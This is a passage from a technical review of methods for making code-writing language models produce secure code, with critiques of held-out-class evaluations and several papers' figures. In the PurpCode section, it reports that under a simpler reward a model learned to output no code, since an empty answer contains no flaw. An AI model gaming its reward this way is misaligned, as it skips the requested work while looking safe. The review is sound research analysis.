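About 87% of the average gain remained on both measures. This is the best evidence that a steering vector can protect against a mistake absent from the data used to build it, but many of the ten mistakes are closely related. Four of the repairs replace a predictable value with a random one, two replace a weak hash function and two increase a number. When fixed salts are left out, for example, fixed keys remain in the data. Only two categories, an insecure encryption mode and hard-coded passwords, have no obvious relative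 among the other nine. The researchers also used all ten categories to choose the layer and the steering strength.

CrypSteer's results also show that similarity between vectors does not reliably predict whether steering will transfer. With all categories included, the shared vector produced a higher share of programs that were both secure and valid than vectors made for the exact language and mistake under test. This held on all five models (57.2% against 52.3% on Llama). Much of what distinguishes the specific vectors must therefore do little to make the code safer, so a low similarity between the vectors for SQL injection and deserialisation would not rule out transfer between them.

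Results so far suggest that steering harder would not compensate when only a small part of a vector carries over to a held-out class. Doubling CrypSteer's strength lowered the share of secure and valid programs on four of the five models. When Wendlinger and colleagues tripled the strength of SCS-Code on Llama3.1, its secure-and-functional rate fell to 48.4%, below the 49.3% they measured without steering. Building the vector from more kinds of flaw is more promising, because it can strengthen the part of the vector that the classes share without pushing the hidden state further from its normal range.

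## Retrieval and prompting: supplying or recalling security knowledge

Retrieval and prompting change a model's input text without directly modifying its weights, hidden states or decoding, so developers can use them with commercial models available only as online services. Researchers justify these defences with two explanations of why models write insecure code. For example, a model might write code that loads a user's YAML data with `yaml.load`. It may not have learned that this function can run an attacker's code, in which case the prompt should supply that information. Or it may have learned this but failed to apply it because the request didn't mention security, in which case a reminder should be enough.

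If models lack security knowledge, a defence that retrieves known repairs from a collection should help much less with vulnerability classes missing from that collection. If models only need reminding, a defence should work without such a collection on any class they learned about in their original training.

### SecCoder: one retrieved example

*SecCoder* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2024) is a retrieval defence explicitly designed to generalise. It turns the developer's prompt and each of 596 secure programs into vectors, finds the program whose vector is closest to the prompt's, and adds that program to the prompt. When the task is to return an array element, for example, SecCoder retrieves code from an unrelated project with the check `drive >= 0 && drive < N_DRIVE`, which the model can then imitate.

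Zhang and colleagues report that SecCoder improved security by an average of 12.07% on "unseen test cases" and beat SVEN by 7.20%. However, only SVEN was tested on held-out classes. The team retrained it on data that excluded the nine test classes, while SecCoder's collection of 596 programs came from those same nine classes. The result suggests that a relevant example helps more than training on other classes, but it is not evidence that SecCoder helps with a class absent from its collection.

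### RESCUE: guidelines distilled from repairs

Most of the code in a real repair is unrelated to security, so whole programs make poor examples. In *RESCUE*, Shi and Zhang (2025) show a web-page function of about 50 lines in which the repair changes only one line, from `yaml.load` to `yaml.safe_load`. When they ran SecCoder on six newer models, the secure-and-functional rate fell by an average of 1.2 points.

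The RESCUE method starts with 704 repairs from SafeCoder's training data and condenses them in two ways. First, it groups the repairs by weakness class, and GPT-4o summarises each group ten repairs at a time. GPT-4o then summarises those summaries until each class has one list of guidelines and one description of typical causes. A guideline might tell the model to replace `yaml.load()` with `yaml.safe_load()`. Second, a program analysis trims each repaired program to the statements that affect the changed lines or depend on them. This shortens the average secure program from 91 lines to 17.

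When a request arrives, the model writes a draft and a short explanation of what could go wrong. RESCUE compares the explanation with the stored causes, and the function calls in the draft with those in the stored repairs. Each comparison ranks the weakness classes, and a formula merges the two rankings:

score(d) = Σ Vᵢ(d) / (rᵢ(d) + 60)

Here rᵢ(d) is the rank of class d in comparison i. Vᵢ(d) is 1 if the match is strong enough and among the top ten, and 0 otherwise. A class that ranks third in both comparisons scores 2/63, or 0.032. A class that ranks first in one but matches too weakly in the other scores 1/61, or 0.016. RESCUE takes the four highest-scoring classes, finds the most relevant trimmed program in those classes, and adds it to the prompt along with the guidelines for its class.

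RESCUE has no guidelines for a held-out class, so it either adds guidelines from another class or, if every match is too weak, adds nothing.

Shi and Zhang tested RESCUE on a version of CodeGuard+ with 94 tasks, 52 from vulnerability classes that RESCUE's collection covers and 42 from held-out classes. The table gives secure-and-functional rates.

| Model | Covered classes, plain prompt → RESCUE | Gain | Held-out classes, plain prompt → RESCUE | Gain |
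|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 68.2% → 78.1% | 9.9 | 49.3% → 50.2% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 76.8% | 20.2 | 44.5% → 49.9% | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.6% → 73.3% | 8.7 | 52.8% → 55.0% | 2.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.2% → 64.2% | −1.0 | 39.5% → 46.2% | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.1% → 76.9% | 5.8 | 56.4% → 60.7% | 4.3 |

The average gain was 8.7 points on covered classes and 3.9 on held-out ones. The models had more room to improve on the held-out tasks, where they started at an average of 48.5% compared with 65.1% on the covered ones, so a lack of room can't explain the smaller gain. That gain amounts to about one and a half of the 42 tasks. All five models improved on the held-out tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but their results aren't independent because they all attempted the same tasks. Llama improved only on the held-out classes.

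Shi and Zhang give three possible reasons for the held-out gain. Related classes share repairs, as different kinds of buffer overflow do. Some guidelines are general enough to apply to many classes. Text about security may also prompt the model to use knowledge it already had. The first two reasons are forms of transfer from the collection, while the last is the second diagnosis and would not require a collection. The experiment can't separate them because it has no comparison in which the model reads security advice irrelevant to the task.

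RESCUE's knowledge seems to carry over better between languages, as SafeCoder's did. Its collection contains only Python and C/C++, yet the secure-and-functional rate on Go and JavaScript tasks from CWEval rose by 4 to 6 points for two models, and by 21 and 16 points for DeepSeek-V3.

### SEEK: searching the CWE hierarchy

The CWE hierarchy, which places narrower weakness classes beneath broader ones, might help a defence find a useful repair when the exact class has none. *SEEK* (Gadey, Tohn and colleagues, 2026) attaches 964 real repairs to a graph of 969 weakness classes. A planner model, Gemma4-31B, uses the request to identify classes that might apply, and generates a likely cause and a short vulnerable code example for each. SEEK then searches the repairs attached to each identified class and to the classes directly beneath it, going down one more level if it finds none. A second agent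 discards irrelevant repairs, and the rest go into the prompt.

When Gemma4-31B also wrote the code, SEEK raised the secure-and-functional rate on the 94 CodeGuard+ tasks from 64.7% to 77.4%. On the 23 tasks from 13 vulnerability classes with no repairs in the graph, the rate was 85.2%, which Gadey and colleagues describe as strong generalisability.

The 85.2% does not show that SEEK improved on the undefended model, because no score is reported for that model on the same 23 tasks. It could have scored 60% or 85%. If the 85.2% comes from the same run as the 77.4%, SEEK scored only about 75% on the other 71 tasks, for whose classes it did have repairs. Missing repairs are unlikely to help, so the 23 tasks were probably easier.

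It is also unclear how often SEEK found anything to transfer, because Gadey and colleagues don't report how many of the 23 tasks ended with the original prompt. SEEK only searches downwards, to narrower entries, and some of the 13 classes, such as eval injection (CWE-95), have none. If the planner correctly names one of these classes, SEEK finds no repairs and sends the model the original prompt. Repairs could transfer to these classes only if the planner named a different class that has them.

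The hierarchy seems to help overall. Replacing the graph search with an ordinary search of all the repairs lowered the rate over the 94 tasks to 73.4%, so ordinary retrieval accounts for about two thirds of SEEK's gain. Repeating this comparison and the undefended run on the 23 held-out tasks would show whether the hierarchy helps there, where it should matter most.

### PromSec: withholding classes from a prompt optimiser

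PromSec, the defence that repeatedly rewrites the prompt, includes a neural network trained on flawed programs, so it has both trained and held-out vulnerability classes. In each round, a language model writes a program and a static analyser (Bandit, for Python) counts its flaws. If there are any, PromSec converts the program into a graph of its possible execution paths, and the neural network edits the graph to remove flaws. PromSec then turns the edited graph back into code and asks the language model for a prompt that could have produced that code. The next round starts from this prompt, and the process runs for at most 20 rounds.

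Nazzal, Khalil and colleagues (2024) tested PromSec on programs with flaws from classes they had removed from its network's training data: command injection (CWE-78) alone, command injection and SQL injection (CWE-89) together, and hard-coded passwords (CWE-259). They report only a slight decrease in effectiveness each time, but they show the results in bar charts without giving the numbers.

Withholding both injection classes together was a good choice, since their repairs are similar. But the experiment withheld the classes only from the network. Bandit still checked for them in every round, and the loop ran until Bandit found nothing or the rounds ran out. The language model had up to 20 attempts to write code that Bandit wouldn't flag, and Bandit then evaluated the result. In a separate test with no classes withheld, removing the network made PromSec much worse at eliminating flaws, so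 repetition probably doesn't explain the whole result. Running the held-out test without the network would show how much repetition contributes.

The test also provides little evidence about whether the code is usable, because Nazzal and colleagues judged functionality mainly by how closely the graphs of the old and new programs matched. When Tessa and colleagues ran the programs in their audit, 60% of PromSec's output didn't work.

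### Evidence that models already have the knowledge

SEEK's planner is a general-purpose model, yet it can often name a plausible weakness from the request alone. Other work also suggests that models know more about security than their code shows. *SoK* questioned models about secure-coding principles in ordinary language before asking them for code. All the models did well above chance, so a lack of relevant concepts can't fully explain their insecure code. *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that write a flaw can also identify and explain it when asked directly. Yu and colleagues similarly found that probing a model's hidden state detected flaws more accurately than asking the model.

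A reminder may still fail, because a model that can explain why `pickle` is dangerous may not recognise the danger when writing a program about something else.

*Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested reminders more directly with a method called BRACE. A selector model, again Gemma-4-31B, reads the request and predicts which weakness classes might arise. BRACE looks these up in MITRE's catalogue, discards any that aren't listed, and adds the official names, descriptions and recommended precautions to the prompt. It supplies no example programs, and the code model needs no further training.

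In the first version of the paper, Xu and colleagues called the method SPARK and argued that common coding patterns suppress a model's internal representations of security. In the current version, they make a narrower claim about behaviour and state that their analysis doesn't identify a cause inside the model.

Their main evidence comes from CyberNative, a collection of programming requests that tend to lead models to write insecure code. The table gives the share of programs that a trained classifier judged safe, averaged over four open models and three languages.

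| What the model received | Judged safe |
|---|---|
| A general request for secure code | 33.9% |
| Random weakness classes with official descriptions and precautions | 44.2% |
| The model's own review of its draft, followed by a repair | 54.9% |
| Up to three predicted classes, by number and name only | 88.0% |
| Predicted classes with official descriptions and precautions | 91.2% |

The result from prompts that give only the CWE name is the best evidence for latent knowledge. The name of CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", mentions no safe function, so a model that responds by choosing one must have learned it beforehand. Some names are more helpful, such as that of CWE-120, "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input", which almost states the repair.

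The experiment shows that models know repairs, but it is weaker evidence that they know when to use them, because the diagnosis came from a separate selector larger than any of the four models writing the code. In a separate test on CWEval, Gemma-4-31B included the exact class among its first three predictions for 58% of tasks, compared with 33% for Qwen3-8B and 9% for Gemma-3-4B. The models' weaker results when reviewing their own drafts also suggest that diagnosis is harder than repair, though that procedure differs from BRACE in other ways too.

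Latent knowledge also depends on the model. Shi and Zhang point out that He and colleagues found little benefit in adding CWE descriptions to prompts for the older models used for SafeCoder. SVEN's developers had no success with a security comment on CodeGen. These models may have lacked the knowledge or followed instructions poorly.

### How much a reminder adds when the code has to run

CyberNative probably exaggerates BRACE's benefit. Some of its requests explicitly demand something unsafe, such as copying a long string into a short buffer with `strcpy`. A model that complies may still be able to recognise the danger, so its failure partly measures obedience. The classifier also doesn't check whether a program does what was requested. In the paper's example, a program asked to store the text "This is a long string" counts as a success even though it stores a shortened version. The classifier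 was right on 84% of 142 generated Python programs that the team labelled by hand.

The gain is smaller on CWEval, which runs the programs. The figures are averages over six models and measure how often at least one of ten attempts succeeded, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. CodeGuarder is another retrieval method.

| Prompt | Working program | Program both working and secure |
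|---|---|---|
| Plain | 81.1% | 49.7% |
| General request for secure code | 80.8% | 61.9% |
| CodeGuarder | 76.6% | 58.1% |
| RESCUE | 78.4% | 64.7% |
| BRACE | 78.9% | 69.6% |

BRACE scored 19.9 points higher than the plain prompt, but the general request for secure code alone gained 12.2. Naming specific weaknesses added the other 7.7, far less than the gap of more than 57 points on CyberNative. RESCUE, which uses a collection of repairs, scored slightly higher than the general request and lower than BRACE. That fits the second diagnosis, although RESCUE's collection doesn't include all of CWEval's languages.

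BRACE has no training examples and its catalogue covers every class, so no class is held out in the usual sense. Its protection should instead fail where the selector misses a weakness or the code model hasn't learned the repair. Xu and colleagues note that if the selector predicts an open redirect when the real risk is server-side request forgery, a related weakness, the recommended precautions are not sufficient. The paper reports only averages, not results for each class, so it is unclear where such failures concentrate.

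In BRACE, prompting with random weakness classes raised the share of safe programs on CyberNative by ten points over the general request, even though most of the classes were irrelevant to the task. Guidelines from the wrong class could likewise have contributed to RESCUE's 3.9-point gain on held-out classes by making the model more careful. Running RESCUE's 42 held-out tasks with random guidelines, and again with only the name of the correct class, would show whether the repairs themselves contribute anything.

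### What security prompts cost

Reminders can make programs less likely to work. In Huang and colleagues' tests, described earlier, a security instruction helped one model but hurt another. Xu and colleagues measured this effect on BaxBench, a benchmark of complete web back ends that testers run and attack. The table gives Gemma4-31B's first-attempt results with a plain prompt, a general request for secure code, and BRACE, in that order.

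| Language | Functional rate | Secure-and-functional rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 73.2% → 70.5% → 67.0% | 36.6% → 42.0% → 43.8% |
| JavaScript | 59.8% → 54.5% → 51.8% | 34.8% → 34.8% → 35.7% |
| Go | 64.3% → 70.2% → 69.1% | 28.6% → 34.5% → 48.8% |
| All | 65.9% → 64.6% → 62.0% | 33.8% → 37.3% → 42.2% |

The general request lowered the functional rate by 1.3 percentage points overall and BRACE lowered it by 3.9, but both raised it in Go. The conditional security rate rose from 51% with the plain prompt to 58% with the general request and 68% with BRACE, which on average more than made up for the programs that broke. The exception was JavaScript, where the general request broke more programs without producing any more that were both secure and functional.

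More elaborate prompting can reduce functionality far more than RESCUE did. Shi and Zhang tested INDICT, in which critic models repeatedly comment on the security and usefulness of a draft. Averaged over six models, INDICT raised the raw security rate by 15.9 points but lowered the functional rate by 43.5, so the secure-and-functional rate fell by 23.0. RESCUE lowered the functional rate by only 2.7 points.

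Adding detail to prompts doesn't reliably help. Nazzal and colleagues compared seven prompts for repairing insecure code, ranging from no information about the flaws to their classes, line numbers and the analyser's confidence. The prompt with no information worked best for about a third of the programs. Gemma-3-4B produced safe C++ programs 57.0% of the time when given BRACE's full descriptions and precautions, compared with 86.6% when given the names alone.

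Prompts also become less effective when they list too many weaknesses. Xu and colleagues got their best results with three to five. With 100, the share of C++ programs judged safe fell below 40%, and generation took about five times as long as with none. A developer who doesn't know which flaw to expect therefore can't cover every class by pasting a large part of the catalogue into the prompt.

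## SecPI: training models to reason about security

*SecPI* (Wang, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to look for security weaknesses without being asked. A security prompt, by contrast, works only if someone adds it to every request, and BRACE also needs a second model to name the likely weaknesses. SecPI is designed for reasoning models, which write out their working, called a trace, before they answer. The team includes the creators of SVEN, but SecPI uses no labelled vulnerable code. Its held-out test is stricter than most because it withholds a whole family of related weakness classes at once.

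### Removing the prompt after the lesson

SecPI starts from KodCode-V1, a general collection of 487,000 synthetic programming problems. OpenAI's o3-mini model reads a problem with its solution and lists the weakness classes that a plausible solution could contain. SecPI keeps only the problems with at least one listed class, which leaves 1,327 Python problems with labels from 100 classes. The most common labels are uncontrolled recursion (210 problems) and path traversal (201).

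A teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, then solves each task with an added instruction to identify possible weaknesses, write working code and make sure it contains none of them. The instruction doesn't name any class of weakness, so the teacher has to work out which ones could occur.

Finally, the target model trains on the teacher's trace and code, but without the security instruction. Write x for the task, s for the instruction and y for everything the teacher writes:

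y ~ P_teacher(· | x, s)

L = −Σ log P(y_t | y_<t, x)

The teacher's input includes s and the target model's doesn't, so the target can lower this loss only by making a security analysis likely after an ordinary request. SVEN and SafeCoder concentrate their losses on the few tokens that a repair changed, while SecPI's loss also covers the reasoning that led to the repair.

One test task asks for a C function that reads a named file from a given folder. Before training, QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, wrote code that only joined the folder and the file name, so a name like `../../etc/passwd` would escape the folder. In the printed trace, QwQ writes that a name containing `../` would lead outside the folder, but then that this is perhaps the caller's responsibility. This contradicts the team's claim that the trace did not consider path traversal at all.

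After SecPI training, path traversal appears early in the model's reasoning trace. Its code rejects names that contain slashes, works out the file's true location and checks that this location begins with the folder's path. The last check is flawed because `/home/user/dataset` also begins with `/home/user/data`, so a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) could lead into the neighbouring folder. This example appears in the trace, but with the wrong conclusion that the check would catch it.

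### Safer code, but less of it works

The main test is CWEval (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which runs each program to check both function and security. The table compares the untrained model with a plain prompt, the untrained model with the teacher's security instruction, and the SecPI-trained model with a plain prompt. The functional rates come from dividing the secure-and-functional rate by the conditional security rate.

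| Model | Secure-and-functional, plain prompt | With the instruction | SecPI | Conditional security rate, plain → SecPI | Functional rate, plain → SecPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2% | 60.7% | 62.2% | 57.5% → 87.5% | 84% → 71% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 46.9% | 48.1% | 54.1% | 63.4% → 85.2% | 74% → 63% |
| Qwen 14B, distilled | 29.6% | 32.9% | 37.1% | 53.7% → 75.4% | 55% → 49% |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 40.8% | 46.7% | 49.2% | 60.9% → 79.8% | 67% → 62% |

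"Distilled" models are ordinary models that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

SecPI made working code much safer on all four models. For QwQ, the share of programs that worked but were insecure fell by about 27 points, from 36% to 9%. The share that worked and were secure rose by 14 points, and the share that didn't work rose by 13. In SecVecCoder's held-out result, by contrast, nearly all of the gain came from programs that had previously failed their functional tests.

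Wang, Mündler and colleagues call the functional loss small, based on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, where QwQ lost 6.8 points and the 14B model lost 7.0, while the other two gained 2.1 and 1.5. The CWEval figures imply losses for all four models, larger than on LiveCodeBench for three of them. The team suggests mixing ordinary coding tasks into the training data, as SafeCoder does.

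Without training, the instruction alone provides 12.5 points of QwQ's 14.0-point improvement, though it helps the other models less. SecPI beats the instruction by 1.5 to 6 points, and developers don't have to remember to include the instruction in their prompts.

Newer models still write insecure code, so such a defence could still help. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* ran 32 models on CWEval with plain prompts. Among the latest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained QwQ's share is lower, at 9%, but its programs fail much more often than Gemini's, 94% of which worked.

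On BaxBench, where models write complete web back ends, SecPI raised the share of QwQ's solutions that were both secure and functional from 18.4% to 22.0%. The team had first trained the models on similar back-end tasks because their scores were otherwise too low for a useful comparison.

None of these results measures protection on held-out classes. The training tasks are labelled with 100 classes, including many of the 31 that CWEval covers.

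### The comparison with PurpCode

Wang, Mündler and colleagues compare SecPI with PurpCode, an earlier method that also trains models to reason about security but tells them which weakness to consider. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) starts with programs from 90 weakness classes in which a static analyser had confirmed a flaw. A language model then writes requests likely to provoke similar flaws. The first stage of training uses reasoning traces written with a hint about the expected flaw. For a request to load a YAML file, for example, the trace should mention improper input validation and recommend `yaml.safe_load`.

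The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 78,000 code-security prompts. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Secure code earns 1 point, insecure code earns 0 and a refusal earns 0.8. Liu and colleagues had found that, with a simpler score, the model learned to write no code, since an empty answer contains no flaw.

In the SecPI team's tests, PurpCode had a secure-and-functional rate of 30.9% on CWEval, half that of QwQ with SecPI. Much of this gap is probably due to differences between the models rather than the training methods. PurpCode solved only 26.3% of LiveCodeBench problems, while QwQ solved 59.4% before any security training. PurpCode's developers also focused on Python, whereas SecPI's comparison covers five languages. They evaluated PurpCode with safety guidelines in the system prompt, but the comparison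 lists only a plain prompt. Training the same model with each method would be a fairer test.

PurpCode's gains also depended on the benchmark. On CodeLMSec, which uses CodeQL to look for flaws but doesn't check whether the code works, PurpCode raised a 14-billion-parameter model's security score from 39.6% to 98.4%. On the Python part of CWEval, which requires code to be secure and to work, the same model went from 48% to 52%. All the scores in that comparison are multiples of four, which suggests 25 tasks, so the gain was probably a single task. Liu and colleagues did not test any vulnerability classes withheld from training.

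### Withholding a whole family of weaknesses

Withholding a single CWE is a weak test, because a related class left in the training data may need the same fix. SVEN's gain on array indexing, for example, probably comes from a bounds check that a related class in its training data also needed. Wang, Mündler and colleagues therefore sorted the classes into two families. The injection family has 27 classes in which outside data reaches something that interprets it, including SQL injection, cross-site scripting, path traversal and deserialisation. The memory-safety family has 15, including buffer overflows, integer overflow, null pointers, excessive memory allocation and infinite loops. They trained QwQ only on tasks whose labels all belonged to one family, then tested it on CWEval tasks from the other.

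Training on injection raised the secure-and-functional rate on memory safety by 8.9 points, and training on memory safety raised the rate on injection by 24.8 points. By comparison, SafeCoder's average gain on held-out classes was 1.6 points, on a measure that doesn't require programs to work.

The second result is more surprising because limiting how much memory a program requests is unrelated to escaping text for a web page. If the model had learned only the repairs in its training tasks, it should have improved very little on injection.

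The families aren't perfectly separated. The injection family includes improper input validation (CWE-20), a broad class that could reasonably cover checking an array index. It also includes the use of dangerous functions (CWE-676), for which MITRE's example is `strcpy`, a common cause of buffer overflows. But every training task is in Python, where programmers rarely handle buffers directly, so the model probably learned little about memory errors in C from these two classes. CWEval's dedicated memory-safety tasks are in C, so they tested the model on a new language as well as a new family.

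Unequal room for improvement may explain why the two gains differ so much. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* found that the dedicated memory-safety tasks had the lowest share of insecure working code on all 32 models it tested, but that on most models, almost all working programs for two injection classes, log injection and HTTP response splitting, were insecure. QwQ was not among the 32, but if it follows the same pattern, it had much more room to improve on injection than on memory safety.

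### Errors in the published figures

The abstract of *SecPI* gives the gain from injection to memory safety as 9.9, while the results table gives 8.9. The research group's web page, as stored in May 2026, still had 9.9 and listed only the original preprint.

More seriously, the same table lists secure-and-functional rates that are higher than its conditional security rates, which is impossible. Both rates count the programs that are secure and work, but the secure-and-functional rate divides that count by all the programs generated, not just the working ones.

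The two columns may be swapped. If so, the gains of 8.9 and 24.8 points would be in the conditional rate, and the 24.8 would fit the main results, where SecPI raised that rate by 19 to 30 points but raised the rate of secure-and-functional programs by only 7 to 14.

A swap would weaken the held-out result but not overturn it. SecPI's training makes programs fail more often, so a higher conditional rate could hide a loss of usable programs, as it did for DeepGuard. Until the team corrects the table, the result is good evidence that some protection carried over between the families, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

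### Did the traces cross the boundary?

The team split the tasks by weakness label and describes this as ensuring that training and testing have no weakness types in common. But the teacher model's traces could discuss any weakness, not only the labelled one. A trace for an injection task could therefore explain how to prevent a buffer overflow, and training would teach the model to reproduce that explanation.

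The paper's appendix shows that the teacher goes beyond a task's expected weakness. One training task asks for a program that updates a Python package, where the expected flaw is command injection. The teacher's trace covers that flaw, but also downloading code without checking its integrity (CWE-494) and failing to verify a server's certificate (CWE-295). Neither is in the injection or memory-safety family.

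After SecPI training, QwQ's trace for the file-reading task lists buffer overflows, out-of-bounds reads and null pointers alongside path traversal. The style of analysis SecPI teaches can therefore cover both vulnerability families in a single answer. But the trace concerns C code and comes from the model trained on all 1,327 tasks, so it doesn't establish that the injection-only training data mentioned memory errors.

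The leak is probably smaller when the model trains on injection and is tested on memory safety, because the teacher is unlikely to explain C buffers when given a Python task. It could be larger in the other direction, because a Python task about memory use may also involve a file name or a command. One could measure the effect by searching the training traces for weaknesses from the withheld family, deleting the matches and retraining.

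### A habit of searching

The team's explanation is that SecPI teaches models to consider what could go wrong with a task and then prevent it. Unlike a particular repair, this procedure could work on any vulnerability class the model is already capable of fixing, and the prompting experiments suggest that models are capable of fixing many.

Four further experiments on QwQ are relevant to this explanation. In one, the team told the teacher exactly which weakness to avoid in each task. Naming the weakness was the best way to prompt an untrained model, but training on the resulting traces worked much less well than training on traces from the open-ended instruction. The labelled traces contain a suitable fix but no search for the problem. For the package updater, a teacher told to avoid command injection went straight to the standard precaution. Without the label, its reasoning began with the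 possible risk of running a command, moved on to what an attacker could put in the package name, and only then identified the weakness.

That comparison has another possible explanation, because the labelled trace refers to a "requirement" to avoid command injection that the team removes from the input before training. The target model therefore learns from reasoning about an instruction it was not given, which could make the training less effective whether or not searching matters. Rewriting the labelled traces to remove such references would separate the two effects.

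Another experiment replaced the 1,327 tasks with the same number of tasks that a classifier had judged irrelevant to security. The teacher still received the security instruction.

| Training tasks | Secure-and-functional rate | Conditional security rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 57.5% |
| Competition problems | 45.9% | 65.0% |
| Practical tasks unrelated to security | 55.8% | 83.4% |
| Practical security-relevant tasks | 62.2% | 87.5% |

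(The paper's table for this experiment gives 63.2% in the last row, but its stated gain of 14.0 points matches the 62.2% reported elsewhere.)

Training on practical tasks with no apparent security risk produced 86% of the gain in the conditional rate and just over half of the gain in the secure-and-functional rate. None of these tasks had a security label, so in a sense every weakness class was held out. This is not a clean held-out test either, because the traces could still mention weaknesses and their repairs. But the gains are hard to explain if the model learns mainly from repairs to the training tasks.

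This explanation doesn't fully account for the poor result with competition problems. Those traces also follow the instruction to look for weaknesses, yet training on them made the model slightly worse overall. The team suggests that self-contained puzzles contain no real risks, so the teacher's security remarks are mostly invented. Practical tasks use files, networks and outside libraries, which give the teacher something to analyse. The model apparently needs examples in which the search for weaknesses relates to the code, rather than just following the form of a checklist.

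Comparing teachers helps show where the gain comes from. When QwQ was trained on its own traces instead of DeepSeek-R1's, its secure-and-functional rate rose by 8.6 points, to 56.8%. Its own traces could not have contained repairs that were new to it, so this gain must come from using its existing knowledge more often. DeepSeek-R1's traces added another 5.4 points, which could reflect new knowledge or just more careful analysis. Training on traces from the weaker distilled Qwen model left the secure-and-functional rate unchanged at 48.2%, although the conditional rate rose by 17.8 points.

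SecPI needs few examples. Training on 437 tasks, a third of the full set, raised the secure-and-functional rate by almost ten points. That is about six labels for each of the 100 classes, which seems too few to teach reliable repairs for all of them but could be enough to teach a general habit of reasoning about security. Most of the functional loss on LiveCodeBench also appeared by this point, and the rate then stayed roughly level as the team added more tasks.

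As expected, QwQ's traces on CWEval mentioned security more often after training. The share containing a general security word, such as "attack" or "sanitize", rose from 45.5% to 100%. The share of expected weaknesses for which a trace contained a relevant keyword rose from 14.5% to 51.8%. The trained model still did not clearly name the weakness in about half of the cases, although 87.5% of its working programs were secure. The keyword lists may miss other wordings, or the model may add general checks that prevent flaws it never identifies.

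None of these experiments used the split between injection and memory safety. If training only on injection taught the model to search for weaknesses in general, memory errors should appear more often in its traces on memory-safety tasks than in the untrained model's. The team could check this on outputs it presumably already has.

### From Python to other languages

All of SecPI's training tasks are in Python, but the secure-and-functional rate and the conditional rate both rose on CWEval's C, C++, JavaScript and Go tasks for all four models. Training on SVEN's pairs also carried over to new languages, but inconsistently. A habit of looking for vulnerabilities should depend less on the language, because the question of whether a file name could point outside its folder applies in any language, even though the code that prevents it differs.

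One of the printed C examples shows this. The task is to build a welcome message containing a user's name. The trained model first calculates how much memory the message needs, then returns to the request and identifies that a web page will display the result. It therefore replaces the characters that could start a script. Python programmers would usually call a library function for this, but the model wrote the replacement code by hand, in two passes, so that it could reserve the right amount of memory for the longer text.

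## SecureVibe and Tree-like Self-Play: held-out classes after broader training

SecPI's held-out test removed a whole family of weaknesses from the training data. Two other 2026 studies, Tree-like Self-Play and SecureVibe, removed only individual CWE numbers. Tree-like Self-Play trained on 110 classes and SecureVibe on at least 39, compared with SVEN's nine, so the training data probably includes a class closely related to any absent one.

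### Branches at risky lines

*Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Tree-like Self-Play, a method that trains a model on its own mistakes. The method starts with 1,353 repaired C and C++ functions from DiverseVul, a collection of real security fixes. In each function, a language model marks "risk nodes", the lines where a careless programmer could have introduced a flaw. Two security experts marked 15% of the functions by hand, and the language model's marks matched theirs almost as closely as the two experts' marks matched each other.

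In the paper's example, a C function completes a cryptographic message by calling `CMS_final`. This call can fail, so the repaired function checks the result and stops if it did. During training, the target model receives the program up to the line containing the call and writes its own continuation. It might omit the check, and the program would then continue with an incomplete message if the call failed.

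Training compares the two continuations. Write x for the request, y for the original program, y′ for the version with the model's own continuation, and P_old for the probabilities from the model that wrote it:

g(y) = λ · log [P(y | x) / P_old(y | x)]

L = log(1 + exp(g(y′) − g(y)))

At the start of a round, P equals P_old, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the original program and halves that of the model's version, the loss falls to 0.22 (with λ = 1). The two programs are identical up to the risk node, so only the code from that point on affects the loss. A function with several risk nodes gives several comparisons, like the branches of a tree. After each round, the improved model writes new alternatives and training repeats.

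The vulnerable programs in SVEN's and SafeCoder's data came from programmers rather than the model being trained, so some contain mistakes that the model would rarely make. Self-play avoids this problem, but the published procedure doesn't check whether the model's continuation is insecure. If the model writes a safe continuation that differs from the original, training still makes that continuation less likely.

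### Were the 40 classes new?

Chen and colleagues describe their held-out test in two ways. In one passage, it consists of 150 samples from 40 classes absent from the 110 in the training data. In another, it covers all 40 classes in CodeQL's standard benchmark. These descriptions can both be true if the team withheld exactly those 40 classes, which is consistent with DiverseVul's total of 150. But the paper doesn't list the 40 classes, so readers can't confirm that they were absent from training or see how closely they resemble the 110.

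Different CWE numbers can label the same coding error. Chen and colleagues assign the choice between `strcpy` and the safer `strncpy` to CWE-120 in one place and to CWE-121 in another. If one class were in the training data and the other in the test, the model could pass with a repair it had already practised.

### Vulnerability counts after self-play

The table gives the number of vulnerabilities in the programs each model wrote for the held-out test, with the number of affected files in brackets. "Plain self-play" also trains on the model's own alternatives, but without risk nodes.

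| Model | Original | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain self-play | Tree-like Self-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 64 (51) | 50 (44) | 42 (32) | 34 (27) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 (26) | 58 (39) | 41 (34) | 26 (21) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37 (29) | 56 (46) | 46 (40) | 32 (27) |

CodeLlama's code had 34 vulnerabilities after Tree-like Self-Play and 50 after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues give the first figure as 27, but that is the number of files.

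The reported average reduction of 24.5% appears to be the mean of the three models' percentage reductions. CodeLlama's count fell by 47%, and the two Qwen models' counts fell by about 13% each. Counted by file, the Qwen models wrote only five and two fewer flawed programs on a test with 150 samples, which could easily be chance.

The counts are also rough because an unnamed language model looked for the flaws, and the judges in Dai and colleagues' audit wrongly flagged most clean programs.

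### When imitation adds vulnerabilities

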